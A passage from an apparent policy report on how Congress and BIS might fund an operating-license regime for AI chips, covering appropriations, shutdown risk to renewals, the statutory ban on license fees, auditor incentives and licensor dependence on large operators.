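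Congress had not settled on a final amount when the Senate draft appeared. It had passed a temporary funding bill to keep the government open through December 11 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

The $61 million estimate for the example fleet is less than a third of the increase BIS requested. But Congress would be giving BIS that money for its existing duties, which the November rule on remote computing has just expanded. Most of the previous year's increase went to enforcement, so licensing could remain short of staff even as the agency grows. That split would be less of a problem for a chip licensor, which would need many more inspectors than reviewers.

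Annual funding carries a special risk for operating licenses because a government shutdown could also stop chips from running. If a licensor closed for 43 days and renewal dates were spread evenly over the quarter, licenses would expire at about 945 sites with 2.4 million chips. The law should let the renewal system and its essential staff keep working when Congress hasn't passed a budget. Money that doesn't expire at the end of the year would help. The Senate draft already makes $94 million of BIS's budget available until the agency has spent it.

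Operators could easily afford to pay for the regime. At $12 per chip, a typical site would pay about $30,000 a year. A chip rented out at $2 an hour would earn its annual fee in six hours.

The Export Control Reform Act currently bars the US government from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering an application for a license or other authorization (50 U.S.C. § 4815). That ban would cover operating licenses issued under the same act. The Senate draft lets the Bureau of Industry and Security keep and spend payments it collects for "materials or services," but does not authorize it to charge for licenses.

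Congress could allow fees in the law that created the regime. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Private auditing might avoid the ban on fees without a new law, because operators would pay the auditors instead of the government. A common fund run by BIS would be the best protection against auditors who go easy on operators, but it would look much more like a fee, so it might be the hardest protection to arrange under existing law.

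Fees could also make the licensor dependent on its largest customers. If five operators owned two-thirds of the chips, they would pay two-thirds of the fees, and refusing one of them could cost the licensor 13 percent of its income. The licensor could reduce the temptation to approve these operators by charging for each application whatever the result, and by keeping a reserve large enough to replace a major operator's fees for a year.
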